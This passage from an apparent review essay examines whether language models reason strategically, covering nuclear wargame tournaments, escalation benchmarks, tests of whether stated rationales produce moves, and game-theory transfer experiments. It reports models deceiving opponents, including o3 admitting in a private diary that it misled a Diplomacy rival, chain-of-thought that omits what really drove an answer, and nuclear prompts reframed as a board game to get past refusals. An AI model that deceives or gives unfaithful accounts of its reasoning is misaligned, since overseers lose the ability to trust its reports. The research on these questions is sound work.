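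The models' forecasts were fairly good. Claude's missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to expect too little aggression and Gemini too much. Payne counts a forecast as exact if it falls within 50 points, as 66 per cent of Claude's did. That standard is loose at the bottom of the ladder, where a forecast of limited sanctions would count as exact even if the opponent used artillery. Payne doesn't compare the models with a simple program that always predicts a repeat of the opponent's last action, which might also do well.

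The worst failures came close to deadlines. In one game, Claude was far ahead with one turn left after the current one. It wrote that GPT-5.2 seemed reluctant to use nuclear weapons but that "desperation may override those constraints". It then forecast only a demonstration explosion. GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities instead and won the game. In another game, Gemini relied on GPT-5.2's long record of restraint and forecast a conventional attack, just before GPT-5.2 began a nuclear campaign.

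Payne compares these failures to people's failure to act on risks they see. A less flattering explanation is that the models wrote about 1,200 words per player on each turn, and an assessment of that length will usually mention whichever danger turns out to be real. Claude and Gemini had both been given the deadline, and past restraint is a poor guide to what a losing player will do just before it. Their assessments of GPT-5.2 missed this, although GPT-5.2's reasoning about its own last moves reached the right conclusion.

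### Did GPT-5.2 choose all-out war?

Payne gives two incompatible accounts of the tournament's most extreme moments. In four footnotes he writes that GPT-5.2 chose Strategic Nuclear War, the attack on the capital and population centres. In the main text and an appendix, he writes that it chose 725 in one game and 950 in another, and that accidents raised both to 1000.

GPT-5.2 described one of these moves as "strictly limited to military targets". This was very likely an accurate description of the option it chose, which an accident then escalated to 1000. GPT-5.2 wrote of "multiple tactical strikes", which is how the game describes option 725, and 1000 is exactly three steps above that, the most an accident can add. If GPT-5.2 had deliberately chosen to destroy the enemy's capital, its description would show a startling failure to grasp what it was doing.

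The accident in the other game also makes Gemini's forecast look worse than it was. Gemini had predicted a nuclear threat, and GPT-5.2 chose a far graver one, which the accident turned into an attack. Both accidents came on the final turn of games GPT-5.2 won, so part of its record under deadlines may be luck.

### What the prompts supplied

Payne writes in his abstract that the models "spontaneously attempt deception", and in his introduction that they produced their strategic assessments "unprompted". He told Axios he was surprised how easily they "grasped the potential of deception". But according to his appendices, he prompted the models for most of this. He asked them whether the opponent's signals matched its actions, how well the opponent predicted their own moves, and how well they could forecast and reason about their own reasoning. He also had them enter the signal and the action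 separately, and explain the action in light of their forecast.

The models also received a summary of the opponent's last five turns, with each turn labelled as matching the opponent's signal or escalating beyond it. A model that called its opponent a systematic bluffer may have been doing little more than restating these labels. But the prompts left the models to decide for themselves whether, when, and in which direction their actions should differ from their signals. Accidents happened on 46 turns, and although the prompts invited the models to consider telling the opponent about them, no model ever did.

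The profile of Beta's leader, whom Gemini was playing, is a more obvious source of its apparent self-knowledge. On the first turn, before it had done anything in the game that could show a style, Gemini wrote that its "intuitive with bravado" style and its unpredictability were tools, and that it could separate its public "ideological fervor" from its private, pragmatic calculations. The profile gives the leader's decision style as "Intuitive with bravado" and describes him as unpredictable, pragmatic and full of ideological fervor. Payne also quotes a remark about an "unpredictable reputation" as an example of Gemini's thinking, but his footnote attributes it to Claude, playing the same leader, again on the first turn.

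The profiles account for some of the opponent modelling too. Payne quotes GPT-5.2's description of Gemini as erratic, prone to dramatic gestures and dangerously tolerant of risk, and says that such descriptions "emerged organically". But the briefing GPT-5.2 received on its opponent used nearly the same words, and GPT-5.2 attributed the traits to the opponent's "leadership profile".

Against the charge of priming, Payne argues that the same profiles produced very different play. Every model led both states during the tournament, and he reports that each kept its own style in either role. GPT-5.2 never described unpredictability as a strategy, whereas Gemini did on 29 per cent of its turns. An exercise by the National Security Institute at George Mason University also suggests that profiles have a limited effect. The institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) reports that AI adversaries tended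 to behave like highly rational states even with prompts meant to reflect Russian priorities and institutions.

This is a good answer to the claim that the profiles determined the moves. It doesn't make the quotations from Gemini better evidence of self-knowledge, because a model can have its own style of play and still copy its self-description from the prompt. A distinctive style may also be only a tendency, as with the fingerprints in the prisoner's dilemma tournaments.

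But a model that uses words from its prompt isn't always reciting them. In one scenario, Claude was told that it had high-confidence intelligence of an imminent nuclear attack and faced "certain destruction" if it did not strike first. Claude pointed out that another part of its briefing rated the intelligence as only "moderate with significant gaps", and that acting on it could start the war it wanted to prevent. It opened by returning its forces to their starting positions, and eventually won. Noticing that two parts of the prompt conflicted and working out which should count for more is better evidence of reasoning than any of the passages about reputation and bravado.

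Payne presents evidence for and against the view that the models' reasoning led to their moves. In favour, he notes that the model with the best forecasts won the most games, that Claude explained why it would threaten cities but not attack them and never did attack them, and that the gaps between the models' signals and actions followed patterns. With only three models, the link between forecasting and winning is weak evidence, and a very simple program can act in patterns. Claude's consistency is stronger evidence, but a fixed reluctance to attack cities could have produced both the explanation and the restraint. As evidence against the view, Payne cites GPT-5.2's open-ended games, in which it described its worsening position accurately but still didn't respond in proportion. Even there, the model may have been acting on its reasoning, if it gave priority to avoiding nuclear war over territory.

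### Learning from the same books

Ankit Panda, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Andrew Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, are not surprised that the models escalated. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they argue that the available writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats, commitment and resolve, with much less about how to end a nuclear war after limited use or how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, while officials mostly express their doubts in private, where they can't become training text.

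Panda and Reddie also think that games between models should not be treated as wargames. Wargames exist to study how people decide under pressure, and games between language models produce data about language models. This difference seriously weakens Payne's claim that his results support the theories of Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, two of the leading writers on strategy and perception. Models that have learned from such writers may behave as the theories predict even if the theories aren't true of anyone else. But the difference doesn't count against using the games to test whether models understand strategy, since that requires data about models.

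Human strategists learn from the same books as language models, so training on those books is not in itself a reason to doubt that a model understands strategy. An officer who has studied Schelling shows understanding by recognizing when Schelling's advice applies, and a model can be judged the same way. Public nuclear doctrine would make a good test, because governments write it partly to frighten their adversaries. A competent officer knows this and discounts the doctrine accordingly. A model that takes it as a plain description of what leaders would do has learned the words without understanding their purpose, which is close to what Bender and Koller meant by form without intent.

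People also have sources besides books. Payne suggests that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models may not inherit a taboo that depends partly on emotion. Zhao, a Princeton researcher, went further in Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026), suggesting that models may not understand "stakes" as humans perceive them. But the games can't show this, because nobody dies in them, and a model that treats a game as a game has not misunderstood the stakes. People also launch missiles in board games without horror.

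In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suggest an alternative to Panda and Reddie's explanation, which is that a game's objectives cause escalation, rather than the models' dispositions. In their game, two nuclear-armed states have a border dispute. When the AI players set their own aims, they found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't decide between the explanations. Players could also write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, which may have affected the results. If the objective does make the difference, the models were at least responding to what they had to achieve.

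A much larger experiment supports both explanations to some extent. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini, on 76 escalation scenarios. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, and the highest rate of actual use was 1.9 per cent. Three of the models chose nuclear options more often when the scenario included sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike. When only the name of the state was changed, seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often for North Korea. That may be an association from the training text, or a sensible judgement about a weak state with few other means of defence.

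The same model often gave different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in a random order, and all five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Some of the scenarios are presumably close calls on which a person might also waver, but the inconsistency is still a reason to be careful with Payne's tournament, where a single unusual choice could change the rest of a game.

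*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) comes closest to testing the influence of the training text directly. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. Touchent presented the scenario as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use. GPT-5.2 launched in every English run, even when it was already certain to win. This result is hard to reconcile with Payne's suggestion that training left GPT-5.2 with a lasting reservation about total annihilation, although Touchent's prompt never mentioned civilians.

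Claude Sonnet 4.6 hesitated more, and its decisions depended heavily on the language it reasoned in. In the scenario where it was already winning, the prompt was in English but told it to write its analysis in English in some runs and in Japanese in others. It launched in 93 per cent of the English runs and 37 per cent of the Japanese ones. The rules and the position were identical, so the strategic facts can't explain the difference. Touchent thinks Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, which dwells on victims and loss, brings different associations into the reasoning. Panda and Reddie's argument and the parrot objection both give reason to expect this kind of influence.

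Language had much less effect on Claude Sonnet's launch rate when a launch was the only way to win. It launched in 97 per cent of the English runs and 90 per cent of the Japanese ones. In the same situation, Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model, launched in 90 per cent of the English runs and 43 per cent of the Japanese ones. In one Japanese run it wrote that a nation that chooses genocide to win does not deserve victory. Most of its Japanese answers explicitly mentioned defeat, so the lower launch rate was apparently not due to a failure to recognise that holding back meant losing.

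## Whether the stated reasons produce the moves

In Touchent's game, Claude Opus 4.6 made a remark about genocide that seems to explain why it held back from a nuclear launch. The reasoning in the remark may have led to the restraint, or the instruction to write in Japanese may have caused both separately. The model might also have held back no matter what it wrote, in which case the remark only justified the choice. Researchers call a rationale faithful to the extent that it accurately describes what produced the move.

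A good rationale is weak evidence by itself that the stated reasons produced the move, because a model could write the same words whether or not they affected its choice. If the model gives its move first, the reasons that follow can't have produced it. Reasons that come first can affect the move, but the prompt also contains the rules and the record of play, which may be enough on their own to determine it.

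How often a stated reason and a move occur together is weak evidence that the reason produces the move. Suppose half of a model's opponents are hostile. Against a hostile opponent, the model mentions the hostility 90 per cent of the time and defects 90 per cent of the time. Against a friendly one, it does each 10 per cent of the time. In both cases, neither affects the other. Across all matches, the model will defect in 82 per cent of those where it mentions hostility and 18 per cent of those where it doesn't, even though deleting every rationale would leave its moves unchanged.

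Checking that a model's stated reasons are true doesn't show that they produce its moves. In *GAMEBoT*, Lin, Roberts and colleagues (2025) had 17 language models answer set questions before each move in eight games, and used a program to check the answers. For example, in a game where each player steers a growing line and tries not to crash, the model had to say whether a move left a path of at least ten empty cells. GPT-4o scored only 0.52 out of 1 on such questions. Models that gave better answers also tended to get better results, but a stronger model would probably give better answers and make better moves even if its moves didn't depend on its answers.

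Another approach is to ask a second language model whether the reasons fit the move. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) uses such a judge to score how well a poker rationale agrees with the action, on a scale from 0 to 2. This catches cases where the rationale supports folding but the model raises, though a justification made up to fit the move would still get full marks.

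### Changing the reasoning and rerunning the move

A better test is to alter the reasoning and see whether the move changes. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting a model's reasoning short, rewording it, or adding mistakes to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a researcher could change "the opponent has defected twice" to "the opponent has cooperated throughout" in the model's reasoning, leave the actual record of moves unchanged, and then let the model choose.

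If the model switches to cooperation, the altered sentence affects the move. If it still defects, its stated reasoning may have no effect on the move, or the model may have rejected the altered sentence, as a careful player should, because it contradicts the record.

Deleting text has a different drawback: it leaves the model with a shorter and stranger input than it had in training. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes a way to deal with this in a chess model with four hidden "thoughts", stored as numbers instead of words, between the position and the move. Some of its interventions remove the thoughts, and others put different content in the same places. A further control separates the effect of a shorter input from the effect of losing the thoughts.

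In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues had 27 language models play four-in-a-row on a board of four rows and nine columns. They studied 9,696 pieces of reasoning from the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read, and used a language model to turn each piece into a tree of the moves and replies it mentioned. They then compared two ways of predicting the move. One used the whole tree and worked back from its ends, as Deep Blue did. The other used only the position right after each candidate move and ignored the replies.

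The short-sighted method predicted every model's moves better than the full-tree method did. On turns where only one method was right, the short-sighted method was right 1,236 times and the full-tree method 512 times. When the researchers cut selected paragraphs from the reasoning and had the models choose again, the moves depended mainly on the paragraphs about immediate candidates. They depended much less on the paragraphs that looked further ahead, whereas human players of the same game do use their deeper search.

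The reasoning helped to produce the moves, and it clearly matters in this game, because one model won more often when it was allowed more reasoning. But the most impressive part, the planning written out far ahead, contributed little, so a reader who judged the models by how far ahead they wrote would have overrated their planning. Outside researchers can't repeat the test on the leading commercial models in the study, because the companies release only summaries of the reasoning.

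Researchers can also plant a cause and see whether the rationale mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 per cent. These questions were not games, but games have causes that a rationale would be just as likely to omit. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found that language models often gave the better of two actions a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but a much lower probability when it was labelled B. Those models answered with a single letter and gave no reasons, but if they had written a rationale, it would presumably have discussed the payoffs and not the labels.

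### From reasoning to decision in poker

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) distinguished two ways a poker rationale can go wrong. The model's decision may not follow from its reasoning, or its action may not match its decision. On each turn, the model had to write its estimated chance of winning and the pot odds, which are the amount it must pay to stay in divided by the pot including that payment. It then wrote a rule, a decision and an action, in that order. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than five percentage points above them, and otherwise call (pay to stay in).

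The action almost always matched the decision. In a related test where the models reasoned more freely before stating a decision, Claude Haiku 4.5's action contradicted its stated decision 0.7 per cent of the time. But when Wang ignored the labelled decision and used a simple program to pick out phrases such as "should raise" from the reasoning, the apparent rate rose to 26.4 per cent, often because the program picked up an action that the model had mentioned and rejected. Some reports of unfaithful reasoning may therefore reflect mistakes in how the reasoning was read. The low rate isn't very impressive, though, since the model only has to repeat a word it has just written.

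The decision followed from the reasoning less reliably. In about 11 per cent of its decisions, Haiku wrote down plausible numbers and the correct rule, then chose a different action. In one hand it put its chance of winning at 42 per cent and the pot odds at 16.7 per cent, so under the rule it should have raised. It called instead, explaining that its hand had only "marginal strength against multiple opponents". Of 218 such departures from the rule, 99.5 per cent were towards caution. DeepSeek's reasoning model departed from the rule in the same way in about 3 per cent of its decisions.

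Wang concludes that cautious language overrode the arithmetic, citing an experiment in which telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut its departures from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions. But the rule, which came from the prompt, is crude. Good players often call with a middling hand, because a raise tends to drive out weaker hands and leave stronger ones in. The marginal strength Haiku mentioned may have been its real reason for calling, and a fairly sound one. In that case, Haiku departed from the rule it had copied out but acted on the reason it gave afterwards.

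### Comparing belief with choice

Researchers can also test whether a model acts on its prediction of what the opponent will do. They ask the model for a prediction, calculate the best response to it, and compare that response with the model's move. The prediction doesn't have to be correct, because the test is whether the move makes sense given that prediction.

In the game where GPT-4 repeatedly chose football, it gets 10 points if both players choose football, 7 if both choose ballet and nothing if they differ. If it estimates an 80 per cent chance that the other player will choose ballet, football is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 points on average and ballet 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, so choosing football gives up 3.6 points by its own estimate. If it estimates a 55 per cent chance of ballet, football is worth 4.5 points and ballet 3.85, so football is the better choice.

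The best response changes when the chance of ballet passes 10/17, or about 59 per cent. A single match between belief and choice proves little, since a coin toss would produce one half the time. A model that switched near 59 per cent over many different beliefs would be much more convincing. (The calculation covers one round only. Against a person who might learn to give way, insisting on football could pay off later.)

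Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, built their study around this separation of beliefs from choices. They tested eight language models, including OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in three one-round games. In the first, everyone picks a number, and whoever is closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins.

In another game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and collect 39. Someone who expects the other player to reason this way should ask for 18, and so on. Game theorists call each step a level of reasoning.

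Because these two games are well known, the researchers added a table of payoffs with no story attached. One player picks a row from A to F, and the other picks a column from K to P. If the row player expects L, the best row is C. The best column against C is N, the best row against N is D, the best column against D is P, and the best row against P is F. The chain stops there because P is also the best column against F. The largest number in the table is in another row, so a model can't find F by picking that number.

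When the researchers told the models how many levels the opponent would reason, most found the best response, even when the number was fairly high. The reasoning models did so most reliably. Many of the mistakes in the number-guessing game were arithmetic errors. These results are good evidence that the models can work out what follows from a belief about an opponent, including in a game they are unlikely to have read about. They are weaker evidence that the models act on their own beliefs, because the researchers supplied the belief.

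The models were then free to choose for themselves. In the number-guessing game, most stopped at three or four levels of reasoning, although they could go deeper, and they changed their play depending on the opponent. Against humans, o3 typically reasoned two levels deep, which is sensible because people usually reason only a level or two. Against other language models, it went straight to the equilibrium, where no player gains by changing their choice.

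But in these free games the researchers inferred the model's belief partly from its choice. Almost any number is a best response to some belief about the other players, so the choice is nearly guaranteed to match the inferred belief. The rest of the evidence for the belief comes from the model's written reasoning, which the researchers acknowledge may be unfaithful.

The shekel game has no stable pair of fixed requests, and in equilibrium players randomise over requests from 15 to 20. Several models mentioned this but then nearly always asked for the same amount. In one case o3-mini noted that every request from 15 to 20 was worth 20 on average, and chose 15. That is a best response to an opponent who randomises correctly, but always choosing 15 is a poor habit because an opponent who noticed could ask for 14 and collect 34.

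Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli conclude that strategic reasoning can emerge from "language modeling objectives alone". Their experiments can't show this, because their best-performing models had also gone through training that rewards correct answers. The game without a story is also an undemanding test of strategy, because both players receive the same payoff in every cell of the table, so neither has any reason to mislead or exploit the other.

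### When the model supplies the belief

In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) had three small language models state their own beliefs in five games with hidden information, such as simplified poker. They asked each model for its move and, in a separate request, what the opponent was holding. Depending on the model, between 39 and 53 per cent of moves were best responses to the stated belief, compared with 36 to 38 per cent for random choices. When the researchers excluded situations where a model always made the same move whatever it saw, Qwen chose a best response 19 percentage points more often than chance, Mistral 17 points more often, and OLMo 4 points less often.

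These are weak links between belief and choice, but a mismatch has more than one explanation. As Kingston and colleagues point out, the model may ignore the belief it states, or it may act on a different belief that it doesn't state. The stated belief may also be unstable. Joshi (2026), in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, studied a version of chess in which each player can secretly transfer the king's status to another piece, and the opponent has to guess which one. Changing only the order of the pieces in the prompt shifted about 18 per cent of the probability in one Gemini model's answer to different pieces, so no move could match both answers equally well.

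Joshi's results also show how quickly such findings go out of date. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's guesses about the hidden king scored worse than spreading the probability evenly over all the pieces, and did so again in fresh games. When Joshi rebuilt the test, the same model's deficit shrank by more than half. The next model tested, Gemini 3.7, scored better than the even spread.

Sobotka and colleagues measured how much a model loses by not acting on its beliefs. They gave three open models random two-by-two games against an opponent with fixed habits, and estimated each model's belief about the opponent by asking it and by decoding its internal activity. Playing the best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 per cent of games, and the pattern was the same for stated beliefs. Llama 3.1 achieved only about a third of the possible improvement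 over random play.

The 95 per cent figure sounds worse than it is, because it counts any gain, however small, and a model loses a little if it gives the worse action even a slight probability. Also, in half of all games with four random payoffs, one action is better whatever the opponent does, so beliefs about the opponent don't matter. In the example that Sobotka and colleagues print, action B yields 9.6 or 7.9 and action A yields 4.2 or 4.4. A model that chooses A there has failed to compare the payoffs, whatever it believes about the opponent. With a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three.

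### Defining a concept and using it

A student who can define a best response but can't find one in a table has learned little more than the words. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that language models are often in this position. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades that looked like real settlements.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam can test a person's understanding with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. They call a set of questions about a concept a keystone if no person who misunderstood the concept would answer them all correctly. A language model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still gets the concept wrong elsewhere. If models can do this, passing a human exam doesn't show that they understand the subject.

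The researchers used definitions as keystones, asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, psychology and game theory. The models got 94.2 per cent of the definitions right. For each concept a model defined correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, produce new ones and edit existing ones. The published failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for each of the other tasks. The classification rate is doubled so that random guessing scores 1, which means the models misclassified about 28 per cent of the examples. The following table gives the ordinary error rates for game theory.

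| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when producing an example | Wrong when editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 22% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9% | 63% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 78% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 78% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 | 24% | 56% | 39% |
| Qwen2-VL | 27% | 100% | 51% |

The failures in producing examples are weaker evidence than they look, because each figure comes from at most nine answers and some of the tasks were hard. One task was to construct a game in which a player chooses the first action with a given probability in equilibrium. If that probability is 0.3, the other player's two options must have equal expected payoffs against that mix. For instance, one option could give 7 more than the other against the first action and 3 less against the second, because 0.3 × 7 = 0.7 × 3. Someone who understands equilibrium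 well could get this wrong without pen and paper.

Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but they support this only with selected examples and didn't give the tasks to people who had passed the definition test. Without that comparison, it isn't clear that a definition is a keystone even for humans, since students can memorise definitions too, which is why Turing's examiner asked follow-up questions.

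The researchers tried to meet this objection by requiring some correct classifications as well as the definition, but this helped only modestly. However, they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then answered ten more questions correctly. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time gets ten in a row right only about 35 per cent of the time. The formal definition is stricter still, because it treats any error after the keystone, even a slip, as a sign of misunderstanding.

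Their evidence of incoherence is harder to dismiss. They asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked the same models whether it was an example. In game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself about half the time, which is no better than guessing. A person who did that would not understand the concept, even if they could recite its definition. But OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, contradicted itself only about 1 per cent of the time. So this kind of incoherence was a serious fault in some 2024 models, but it is not a general feature of language models.

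The same o3-mini did worse on another test, in which models wrote questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded the answers. It graded about a third of the answers wrongly. The model was supposed to add a subtle error to some of the answers, so a wrong grade could mean that it had added the error badly rather than graded badly. Either way, a correct definition is poor evidence that a model can use a concept.

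A model's correct action is also poor evidence that the model can explain it. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models make computer programs run faster and adjust the settings used to train other models. When the models sped up programs, their changes worked more often than their explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. When they adjusted training settings, their explanations were right more often than their changes worked, by 30 points. Chacón Sartori argues that understanding requires a proper basing relation, meaning that the agent acts because of the reasons it gives. A good explanation and a good result can't establish that, even together.

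### What won Cicero's games

In Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, make promises that nobody enforces, then reveal their orders at the same time. Meta announced in 2022 that its program Cicero had played 40 online games against people and ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game. The program seemed to have learned to win by negotiating.

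Cicero's design makes it unusually clear how its words related to its moves. A planning program predicted what the other players would do, partly from the conversation, and chose Cicero's orders. A language model then wrote messages to fit the planned moves. The messages could influence the other players, but they were not a record of the reasoning that produced the orders.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues asked whether Cicero had won its games through tactics or communication. They ran about two dozen more games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed its opponents but was poor at deceiving and persuading them, and the researchers concluded that it relied on its tactics. Its victories are good evidence of strategic competence, but they provide little evidence about whether a language model can reason about strategy, because the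 planning program did most of that reasoning.

General language models can now play the full game of Diplomacy without a separate planner or special training, using a program that Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built in *Democratizing Diplomacy*. In a public contest that Duffy ran the same year, OpenAI's o3 was the most successful player, largely because it deceived its rivals. It wrote in its private diary that it had deliberately misled one of them, and then it attacked.

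Here a single model wrote the messages, the diary and the orders. Because the diary agreed with the orders and the messages did not, deception is a better explanation than confusion. This agreement doesn't show that the attack depended on the diary. Testing that would require changing the diary entry and replaying the turn.

### People give unfaithful reasons too

People are often wrong about why they did something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent chose the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly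 have caused it, much as an onlooker would.

This is a good reply to the claim that one unfaithful rationale proves a model understands nothing. The shoppers presumably understood stockings. McDermott doubted that grandmasters know how they find their moves, but nobody concludes that they don't understand chess.

The reply doesn't make a model's rationale better evidence. If people can give plausible reasons without knowing the real ones, a model trained on an enormous number of human explanations should be able to as well. The model may even be better at this than people, because it has read how experts justify moves in games it plays badly. A person usually needs years of practice to explain moves fluently like an expert, so such an explanation is a fair sign of a person's skill, but a model can learn to produce one from text without that practice.

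Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also explained their choices afterwards. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thinking more reliably while they are working on a problem. A rationale that a model writes before its move resembles this thinking aloud more than it resembles the shoppers' explanations, especially when the problem is too long to solve without intermediate steps. The resemblance may be only partial, because the four-in-a-row players wrote out replies several moves ahead and then mostly chose their moves as if they had not.

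## Changed rules and unfamiliar opponents

Editing a model's rationale can show whether the written reasons affected its move, but not where those reasons came from. The model could remember a sound argument from its training text and act on it without being able to work out a new one. Researchers can test for this by changing the game. A model that relies on a remembered strategy should fail when the game looks the same but has a different logic, while a model that understands the logic should still play well when only the wording changes. Keeping a skill when the wording, rules or opponents change is called transfer.

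### Two ways to change the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose a model plays a single round and is told to get as many points as it can for itself. A researcher can keep the prisoners and the words "cooperate" and "defect" from the Prisoner's Dilemma but use the payoffs of Harmony, one of the games in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026).

| What happens | Model's points in the prisoner's dilemma | Model's points in Harmony |
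|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 5 |
| Only the model defects | 5 | 1 |
| Only the other player defects | 0 | 3 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0 |

If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, the expected payoff in Harmony is 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 2*p* for cooperating and *p* for defecting. Cooperating is better by 3 + *p*, whatever the other player does. In the original game defecting was better by 1 + *p*, so the right choice has reversed even though the story is the same.

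The researcher can also keep the original payoffs but replace the prisoners with, say, two neighbours who each decide whether to spend a day clearing a ditch they share. Staying at home is then the better choice for the same reason that defecting was.

| Change | Prediction if the model remembers a strategy | Prediction if it grasps the logic |
|---|---|---|
| Same story, Harmony payoffs | It still defects | It cooperates |
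| New story, same payoffs | It does what people usually do in such stories | It stays at home |

The test works only if the remembered answer is wrong in the new game. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models nearly always defect in one-round dilemmas, so a single round of Harmony is a fair test. In a repeated game, the best-known advice is to start by cooperating, and a model that recited it would happen to play Harmony well. Its reliance on memory would show only if it retaliated after a defection, losing at least 3 points, or defected in the last round.

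### When the story and the payoffs disagree

Lorè and Heydari ran an experiment very close to this design with three older models. The models played each game 300 times as a business meeting and 300 times as a conversation between friends. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed some of the results from the published charts. The table gives the share of cooperative choices.

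| Model | Business, prisoner's dilemma | Business, cooperation dominant | Friends, prisoner's dilemma | Friends, cooperation dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9% | 19% | 32% | 43% |
| Llama 2 | 3% | 86% | 91% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

GPT-4's choices followed the payoffs perfectly in the business meeting story but did not depend on them in the story about friends. GPT-3.5's choices hardly depended on the payoffs in either story, and it usually defected, even where defecting could only lose it points.

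The results for friends may not show a failure of transfer, because a story can change a player's goal as well as the wording of a game. Suppose a player cares about a friend's points as much as its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating then produces a total of 6 points if the friend cooperates and 5 if not, while defecting produces 5 or 2. Cooperation is dominant, so GPT-4 would have been right to cooperate if it interpreted the story as giving it that goal. A fair test of wording therefore has to state the player's goal.

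Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, kept the goal the same but swapped the consequences of "cooperate" and "defect". Under the swapped rules, players who both defect get one year in prison each, and players who both cooperate get three. When the prompt named the iterated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o and a smaller model from Mistral chose "cooperate" in the first round of every run, under both the original and the swapped rules.

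Ong counts this as a complete failure to adapt. Choosing "cooperate" doesn't show that by itself, because under the swapped rules it brings a shorter prison sentence in any single round, whatever the other player does. The models' reasons are stronger evidence, since both recommended Tit for Tat because it starts by cooperating, which relies on the old meaning of the word.

When Ong removed the name of the game but kept the words for the two moves, GPT-4o changed its first move in 14 of 20 runs if it answered directly, but in only 7 of 20 if it reasoned first. In its reasoning, it recognised the dilemma and drew on what it remembered about it. Ong then called the moves X and Y and replaced the prison sentences with lost dollars. Reasoning first, GPT-4o then chose the option that was best for both players 95 per cent of the time under the normal rules and every time under the swapped ones.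 It could work out what the payoffs implied, but familiar words stopped it from doing so.

In *FAIRGAME* (2025), models became more selfish when a repeated dilemma had harsher payoffs and more cooperative when it had milder ones, as theory predicts. This is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, because Huynh and colleagues found that models also respond to larger numbers when the logic of the game stays the same.

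Jia and colleagues also varied the payoffs within each type of game, and their estimates of a model's reasoning depth changed a lot. The low estimate for o1 in the baseline social dilemma roughly halved when the punishment was high, and rose to 1.48 when it was low. But anyone who reasons even one step ahead defects in the baseline dilemma, so a low estimate there may mean only that o1 often cooperated, and isn't good evidence that it reasoned less.

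### Human habits and new incentives

Bargaining offers a finer test because people's usual behaviour there can be expressed as a number. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points with a responder. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who wanted only points would accept any offer above zero, but people often refuse offers below about a third of the total.

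In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) changed one rule so that a responder who refused an offer received 40 points. The best policy is then to refuse anything below 40. A model that reproduces how people usually behave and a model that calculates the best response will both refuse 20 and accept 45, so only offers between about 33 and 40 distinguish them. Bin Tareaf gave each of twelve open models a fixed schedule of offers that included 33 and 37.

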